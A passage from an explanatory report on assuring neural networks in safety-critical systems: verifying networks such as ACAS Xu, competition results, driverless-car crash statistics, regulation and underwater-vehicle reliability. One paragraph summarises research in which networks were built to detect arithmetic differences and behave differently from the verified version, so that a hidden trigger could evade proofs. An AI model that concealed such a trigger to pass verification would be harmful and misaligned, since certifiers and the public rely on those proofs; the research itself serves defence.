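| on | off | 1.6 − x1 + x2 | 0.6 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| off | on | 3.6 − x1 − x2 | 0.6 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| on | on | 3.6 − 2·x1 | 0.6 | (1.5, 1.0) |

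Since y never falls below 0.6, no solution has y ≤ 0, and the property holds for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings in the range. If the engineer widens the range to 0.9 either side of 1, x1 can reach 1.9 and y can fall to −0.2 in the last case. The solver can then return the failure that the four tests missed. The network is right for any disturbance smaller than 0.8, which is the exact limit.

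A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases. Solvers avoid checking most of them, because the input bounds and the switches already set often rule out whole groups. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly in every network. The proof concerns the hardest problems of this kind, and many practical ones are easier.

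Cheng and colleagues used this kind of encoding to compute the top leftward speeds of their highway networks. The computation took 5 seconds for a network with four layers of 10 neurons and 3.7 hours for one with four layers of 50. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, since four layers of 20 took nine minutes and four layers of 25 took 28 seconds.

### Interval bounds

A faster method is to calculate a range for each neuron without deciding whether it is on or off. With both readings between 0.5 and 1.5, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h2. The output y therefore lies between 1.6 − 1 − 1 = −0.4 and 1.6.

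This result is correct but inconclusive, because it doesn't show whether y can fall to 0 or below. The true minimum is 0.6. The estimate is too low because it assumes that both neurons can output 1 at the same time, but h1 reaches 1 only when x2 is 0.5, and h2 only when x2 is 1.5. Such an estimate is called an over-approximation because it includes every output the network can produce, plus some that it can't. If the over-approximation is safe, the network is safe within the bounds. If it isn't, the network may still be safe.

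Splitting the inputs into smaller boxes makes the estimate tighter:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 to 1.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 1.6 |

The last three boxes together cover the whole range, and y is positive in each, which proves the property. This example has only two inputs. Splitting every input is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels, so verifiers for image networks usually split on whether individual neurons are on or off instead, and use tighter bounds than plain intervals.

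### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues applied their solver, Reluplex, to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype gives the same five messages as the aircraft networks Christensen and colleagues studied. It replaced a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

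Reluplex puts off deciding whether a neuron is on or off until it has to. Often, once it had fixed about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined all the others. The researchers checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one. They proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. They also proved a property about distant and much slower aircraft on 41 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing, but the solver ran out of time on the other four.

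Reluplex also found a real fault in one network. With a large vertical separation and a previous message of "weak left", the network was supposed to continue with "weak left" or report "clear of conflict". For at least one input it did neither, contradicting the lookup table. Signs of the discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

### The 2026 verification competition

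Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the ACAS Xu networks have become easy for verifiers. The competition combined the ten properties and 45 networks into 186 problems and allowed just under two minutes for each. Three verifiers solved all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

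Thirteen verifiers took part, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That total says little about any particular use, because nearly a third of the problems involve small networks that classify sentences. The winner's results on individual tasks are more informative (parameters are the numbers that training sets, mainly weights):

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
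|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photos in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photos, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
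| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network with more parameters is not always harder to verify. The winner solved all 18 problems on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed to solve 77 of 200 problems on transformers, a newer type of network, even though the transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

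The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for driverless cars. Two of the three networks had a test accuracy above 95% on German signs. The task's organisers picked three test images at random for each network and allowed disturbances of five sizes, which gave 45 problems. The winning verifier found a disturbance within the bounds that changed the network's answer in 36 of them, and no verifier proved robustness in any of the other nine. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, so ordinary networks may do better.

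Finding a network's failures is easier than proving it has none. A deliberately simple verifier called SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples but completed only 544 proofs, while the winning verifier found 1,182 counterexamples and completed 1,982 proofs.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One such network correctly classified 83.5% of the test images in a standard set of small photos in ten classes. The winning verifier could prove that the network was right and robust on 66.0% of the test images, for changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained and tested for changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Neither figure would be acceptable for a pedestrian detector, and 8 steps is a small change compared with the effect of heavy fog.

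Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and one early-stage verifier 955 times, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Mistaken proofs are harder to catch, because the competition only detects them when another verifier finds a counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample, but the task's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

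The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Certifiers should want this too, because they would no longer need to trust the verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### From "verified" to "safe"

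Even a correct proof establishes safety only if the proved property covers what safety requires, the input bounds match real conditions, the proof covers more than a few sampled points, and the installed network behaves like the one in the proof.

The weakest part of a proof about a network is often the property being proved. Tambon and colleagues describe a proposal by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, under which developers must show that the behaviour they have defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour they want. A solver can't check this. Cheng and colleagues proved that their largest highway network never suggests moving left at more than 3 metres per second when there is a vehicle on the left. At that speed, a car crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 1.2 seconds, so the proof is valid but offers little protection.

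A badly chosen property can also raise a false alarm. One of the ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated message when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which there was a result. The behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous message. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the messages will avoid a collision, and left that for future work.

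Without a full specification of what counts as a pedestrian, researchers usually prove only that the label doesn't change for images close to a given one. The usefulness of such a proof depends on how much change it covers. The competition's moving-camera task has a solve rate of 99%, but it allows only rotations of 0.00025 degrees or movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

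A second network that generates images from a few numbers can be placed in front of the first to get more realistic bounds. The competition includes an aircraft taxiing task of this kind, with inputs for the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems. The same approach could cover a whole range of fog densities, but the proof would apply only to the kinds of fog the generator can produce.

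Proofs around images also cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images. If a verifier proves robustness for 66% of a test set, that percentage is an estimate of how often it would succeed on similar new images and does not guarantee success on any particular one. Katz and colleagues defined a global version of robustness, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must produce similar outputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

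Finally, computers round numbers, and different processors may add them in a different order, so the installed network can give slightly different outputs from the one in the proof. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism, and ordinary rounding errors matter little when the margin is as large as the 0.6 in the small example. But somebody could hide a trigger this way, so a proof is more convincing if it accounts for the onboard computer's arithmetic, though Szász and colleagues argue that this is much harder to compute.

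Supporters of formal verification can reply that many of these objections apply mainly to images. A control network with few inputs can be verified over its whole input range, with no gaps between sampled points, and the bounds are physical quantities such as distance and speed. For each problem in the competition's controller task, a verifier must check every state in a bounded range. It must determine whether all the states that the network labels safe respect the safety limits, and whether a system that starts in one of them will stay within them. Three verifiers solved all 12 problems. Two of them also solved all 80 problems on the stability of a simulated drone, proving 68 and disproving 12.

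The reply seems right for such networks, and a certifier could reasonably give these proofs a lot of weight. But the proofs still depend on a model of the machine. In the drone task, that model is a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, and only flight tests can show how closely it matches the real aircraft in a gust or with a worn propeller.

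## Driverless cars and the evidence that harmful failures are rare

No solver can prove that a whole driverless car is safe, partly because nobody has a complete mathematical model of traffic. Developers and regulators rely on driving records, simulations and track tests. This evidence is statistical, and assessing rare harms takes far more of it than assessing common ones.

### The cars and their networks

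By July 2026, the public could hail a driverless taxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, in more than ten cities. Waymo says it opened its Dallas and Houston services to everyone in August and plans to expand to London, Munich and Singapore. Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of its Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several large cities.

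Many driverless cars have a modular design, with separate components for perceiving, predicting and planning. An end-to-end design replaces these with one network that turns camera images into a path or steering commands. Tesla describes its driving software as end-to-end. Japan raised the subject at the UN in a proposal in October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan said that end-to-end networks respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for detailed maps, but that their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, which makes it difficult to find the cause of a crash.

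With separate modules, engineers can check a stop-sign detector against its own requirements. An end-to-end network may have no output that means "stop sign", so engineers may only be able to observe whether the car stops. If it doesn't, the network may have missed the sign, misjudged the distance or copied human drivers who roll through junctions. Developers can add outputs that show what the network detects, but the steering may not depend on them. Retraining the network to fix one fault can also change the rest of its driving, because all of its driving depends on the same weights.

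Modules that pass their own tests can still fail when combined, so modular and end-to-end designs both need evidence about the whole car. End-to-end designs depend more on that evidence because they have less evidence of other kinds.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has harmful events at a constant rate of λ per mile, each independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is:

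P(no events) = (1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

For 95% confidence, engineers look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would need to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The benchmark changes from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the requirement to about 224 million miles.

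A car that is exactly as deadly as the average driver has a 5% chance of passing this test by luck. A car that is ten times safer still has a 26% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and would then need to drive further:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 435 million |
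| 2 | 6.3 / n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 711 million |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 1.56 billion |

Measuring the death rate of driverless cars takes more miles of driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles in March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271 million in June, so its cars drive about 50 million miles on a software release that stays in use for three months. If nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Including the miles from earlier releases makes the upper bound much smaller, but this is valid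 only if the new release is at least as safe as the old ones. That may well be true of a small update, but proving it takes evidence other than the earlier miles.

### The limits of testing

Aviation's target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours is far more demanding. Showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with a thousand copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the alternative of running several separately written programs and counting on them not to fail together. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would almost never fail at the same moment if their failures were independent. But engineers would have to confirm that independence by watching for joint failures,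 which would take as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a starting belief with new evidence. If someone starts out considering all failure rates equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

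∫e^(−2λt) dλ / ∫e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free. Showing that a system will probably run for a billion hours without a failure requires either more than a billion hours of failure-free testing or strong evidence from another source.

A large fleet could drive enough miles to show whether driverless cars meet their safety target. At 30 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one death in 3 million hours, a target some 300 times less demanding than aviation's. But most of the miles have to come after the cars are already on public roads.

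Other evidence can reduce the number of miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, apply a deliberately cautious Bayesian method to driverless cars. As an illustration, suppose that design reviews and simulations make assessors 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The cautious approach is to assume the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. These put 90% of the probability on exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. If the human rate is h, the odds that the car is safer than human drivers after n miles without a death are:

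odds = 9 × e^(0.9hn)

The odds have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If the assessors start at 50% confidence, they need about 300 million miles.

The method is sound, but the saving comes entirely from the initial 90%, and nobody knows how to convert design reviews into a percentage. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support extreme claims. The method seems useful for the more modest claims made about cars, as long as assessors publish their starting figure so that sceptics can repeat the calculation with their own.

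### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence is in Waymo's *Safety Impact*, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates. The intervals treat crashes as random events and reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own count.

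| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 15 with other vehicles at intersections instead of 404. It had 88 rear-end crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%. Many of those were probably other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, since Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that Waymos rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do.

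The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo limits it to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles, but these involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the average vehicle was in 3.3 crashes per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make their crash rate, relative to human drivers, look almost twice as high as it is.

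### How well the comparison holds up

Critics object that Waymo's cars and human drivers don't face the same conditions. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. None of its five areas gets much snow, and the cars keep to roads Waymo has already mapped. The result therefore applies to a limited operating domain, not to driving in general.

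San Francisco accounts for about 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the injury crashes that the company estimates it avoided. The city's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times that of Phoenix. If that benchmark is too high, the overall estimate is too, but the other four areas together still show a reduction of about 73%.

Differences in reporting could also distort the comparison. Waymo has to report even minor contact. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its reported crashes changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore compares more serious outcomes and raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.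 The airbag comparison uses no correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

The crash count might favour Waymo because it leaves out collisions between other vehicles, even if a Waymo car caused one by braking abruptly. Police data also leave out vehicles that weren't hit, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but it would hide a difference if driverless cars caused such crashes more often than people do.

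These objections cast much more doubt on the size of the reduction than on whether there is one. The advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if the true human rate were less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate.

Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Even if nobody had died in all 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 for human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and any of its three most serious crashes could have been fatal. It points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds that human drivers cause, but a weaker reason to expect few deaths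 of new kinds, such as those caused by a faulty update that affects every car on the same day. Such an update would also break the assumption that events are independent. A good injury record doesn't rule out a serious software fault, and Waymo has had to recall cars that drove past stopped school buses.

Waymo also wrote the comparison itself, but the crash reports are public, other researchers can download the data, and the method has been peer reviewed. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

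Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing for chance variation alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. IIHS still had to use mileage supplied by Waymo.

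Some critics think the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. But if their rate of injury crashes were half the average, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower than theirs. Another concern is that Waymo's new cars are being compared with older ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo worked on with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models.

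Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers in these five areas. That evidence doesn't apply to other companies, and IIHS could not calculate rates for any of them because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. The comparison covers every company that files federal reports, but it can't show how often any of them crashes.

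### What simulation and scenario tests add

Waymo doesn't use its crash comparison to decide whether a new release is safe enough. That decision has to come before the miles, so it depends on tests, many of them in simulation. The idea is to break the crash rate down by situation:

crash rate = Σ (encounters with situation i per mile) × (chance of a crash in situation i)

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked car once every million miles. A developer would have to drive 100 billion miles to see 100,000 such encounters, but can simulate 100,000 versions with different speeds, distances and lighting. If the simulated car hits the child in 20 of these simulations, this situation adds 0.02 collisions per 100 million miles to the car's overall collision rate.

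That figure is only as accurate as its inputs. The child may step out more often near a school, or the simulated camera may produce clearer images at dusk than a real one. The worst problem is that the sum omits any situation nobody thought of, however dangerous.

Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had. A network with different weaknesses might crash in situations that people handle easily.

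Scenario tests can more easily show that a driving system is unsafe than that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The researchers also found dangerous scenarios that nobody had known about. A few thousand miles are plenty to reject a system that crashes this often, but a system as good as Waymo's would need many millions to demonstrate its injury rate.

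Engineers check a simulator by running the same scenario on a track and on the computer, then comparing when the car detects the obstacle, how hard it brakes and where it stops. If the two agree across a range of speeds and weather, the simulator's results are reasonably credible between the tested points but not far outside that range. A proposed amendment to the UN driving rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools they use.

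Regulators can run their own confirmatory tests. According to an April 2026 European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may choose scenarios from the system's description, its operating domain and the manufacturer's safety claims. These tests may be virtual. If an assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test will repeat any mistake built into that simulator, so at least some of the same scenarios should also be run with a real car.

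### The UN driving rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two similar sets of rules under different treaties on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country that has signed the treaty behind the global regulation is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules, in whole or in part, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

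Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Under the rules, a manufacturer has four main duties. It must have an audited safety management system, meaning documented procedures and responsibilities for managing risk throughout the product's life. It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must present a safety case, a structured argument that the driving system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Once the cars are on the road, it must monitor them and report safety problems. The cars must also record data that investigators can use after a crash.

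UN News reports that driverless cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but the rules don't set a numerical threshold. In the guidance proposed to accompany them, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a "competent and careful human driver" is a general point of comparison. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no method is preferred. They could use crash statistics or a model of how an attentive driver reacts. Waymo's comparison with average drivers would therefore be relevant evidence but would not meet the requirement by itself.

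GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This approach makes sense because the same rules have to cover a slow shuttle bus and a motorway lorry, so a single threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Developers could also train a network to pass a fixed set of track tests without making it safer elsewhere. And no manufacturer can drive the 275 million miles needed to check a limit on deaths before launch.

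The drawback is that approval depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. One authority might accept an argument that another would reject, yet under Regulation No. 185 countries are supposed to recognise each other's approvals. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. China is basing its national rules on the UN text but adding more detailed provisions, which seems sensible. Requiring every car to perform a short list of basic manoeuvres wouldn't prove that a car is safe, but it would stop a system like Autoware.Universe from being approved on the strength of a well-written document. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive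 validation" of the technology.

Near misses might eventually provide numerical limits, because they are much more common than crashes. The European Commission tested two candidate measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision at current speeds, on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If each measure were used to compare one crash with one stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and the time measure about 83%. The data came from human drivers, so someone still has to show that a driverless car with fewer near misses also kills fewer people.

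### Self-certification and the Cybercab

Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable US federal safety standards. On 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an audit of the process and technical data behind that certification. The audit, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

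The word "applicable" matters because many of these standards assume that a car has a driver. Tesla may have decided, for example, that a standard for a control operated by the driver's foot doesn't apply to a car without pedals. NHTSA intends to examine how far the certification depended on such decisions. The problem isn't limited to Tesla. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that went through 81 standards to work out how they apply to unconventional vehicles.

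The audit could show that Tesla certified the car improperly, but it won't show whether the network drives safely, because no federal standard sets a minimum level of driving skill for software. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority would have to accept the manufacturer's safety case before the car could go on sale. By contrast, NHTSA can usually act on a dangerous driving fault only after it has appeared on the road.

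Federal rules have changed little since the audit began. In October 2026 NHTSA told the UN working group that it was updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management and testing. The agency is accepting comments until July 2027 and has also asked to renew its crash-reporting order for three years with lighter requirements. IIHS considers the current system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars, mainly because companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Requiring them to report mileage for each software release would be an easy improvement, and it would let outsiders calculate crash rates for Tesla and every other company, which they can now do only for Waymo.

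## Underwater vehicles and reliability in the conditions they will meet

Outsiders can judge Waymo's cars from hundreds of millions of recorded miles, but no underwater vehicle has a comparable record. Underwater vehicles work in small numbers and mostly out of sight, and one that fails may be lost, along with the evidence of why it failed. Evidence that their networks are reliable therefore has to come largely from tests, and a test result is of little use unless it reflects how often the vehicle will meet each kind of condition.

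### What the networks do underwater

Most neural networks on underwater vehicles find objects such as pipelines, cables, wrecks and possible mines in sonar or camera images. Other software uses the results to follow a pipeline, keep a safe distance or steer into a docking cage. Researchers also train networks to plan routes and control the thrusters. According to Cyprus Shipping News' *ClassNK releases Guidelines for ROV/AUV* (2021), the vehicles used to work mainly in ocean surveys and offshore oil and gas, but companies increasingly use them to maintain offshore wind farms and pipelines.

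An autonomous underwater vehicle usually communicates by sound instead of radio. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so a message to a vehicle 3 kilometres away and the reply take 4 seconds in total, and the link carries too little data for live video. Satellite positioning doesn't work underwater, so the vehicle estimates its position from its speed over the seabed and its changes of direction. Small errors add up, and an error of 0.5% in distance travelled becomes 50 metres after 10 kilometres.

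Cameras may have a range of only a few metres in turbid water, and sonar images are hard to interpret. Labelled examples are scarce because the images must be collected by ship and labelled by a specialist. Navies also tend to keep their images of mines secret.

The University of Gothenburg lost its vehicle Ran in January 2024 under the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica. Ran didn't return to its meeting point after a dive, and searchers found no trace of it. The cause is unknown, and the detailed records that might explain it were lost with the vehicle. Nothing suggests that a neural network was to blame. Two years earlier, Ran had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres under the same ice shelf and come back. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 kilometres without a loss shows only that the loss rate is below about 3 per 1,000 kilometres.

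Comparing underwater vehicles with people is also difficult. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) suggest judging the vehicles against human divers and remote operators, but point out that there may be too little data on how often those people make mistakes. They urge makers and operators to start collecting this data.

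### The operational profile

The operational profile is the probability of each kind of input or situation in actual use. Two operators can buy the same vehicle with the same network and get different reliability if one inspects cables in clear water and the other works in a muddy harbour.

Dong and colleagues, who came from the University of Liverpool, Heriot-Watt University, Imperial College London and the British defence laboratory Dstl, use the profile to define how often a network fails:

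λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, such as a camera image. I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. λ is therefore the probability that the network misclassifies the next input.

The definition of "the next input" matters because successive video frames are not independent. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first becomes visible, so each object counts once. This avoids much of the problem with repeated frames of the same stop sign, but six objects on one dive may still share the same murky water and so not be independent.

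Nobody can evaluate the integral over every possible image. The model instead divides the inputs into cells, estimates how often each cell occurs and how often the network fails in it, and adds up the products:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The real cells are tiny, but the example below uses three broad conditions and invented figures to show how the sum works.

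| Condition | Share of actual use | Failure rate | Contribution to λ | Share of test images | Contribution to test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.90 | 0.00009 |
| Murky water | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.09 | 0.00009 |
| Stirred-up silt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00250 | 0.01 | 0.00050 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.00282** | **1.00** | **0.00068** |

The network misclassifies about 2.8 objects per 1,000, and 89% of those failures happen in silt, the rarest condition. A test set collected mostly on clear days gives a rate of 0.68 per 1,000, about a quarter of the actual rate. Halving the failure rate in silt would reduce the overall rate by 44%, compared with about 1% for the same improvement in clear water.

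The test images can still be useful, because the failure rates they give for each condition are correct and engineers only have to replace the test set's weights with the real ones. However, a test set of 10,000 images that matched the profile would include only 100 with silt. About 5 of those should be failures, but the number could easily be 2 or 8 by chance, which would put the estimate of λ anywhere between 0.0013 and 0.0043. It is better to test far more silt images than the profile calls for and then give them their proper weight.

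The profile also has to stay accurate. If the operator moves the vehicle to a river mouth, where the shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, λ rises to 0.0078, nearly three times as high, even though the network is unchanged. Because λ is an average over conditions, the risk on a single dive can be higher than an accurate λ suggests. If silt persists for a whole dive on which the vehicle has to recognise six objects, the chance of at least one error is 26%.

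### From cells to an estimate

Dong and colleagues demonstrate their method on a problem posed by the train maker Siemens Mobility. A network must give each point in a unit square one of two labels. If the labels stood for red and green traffic lights, calling a red light green would be the dangerous error.

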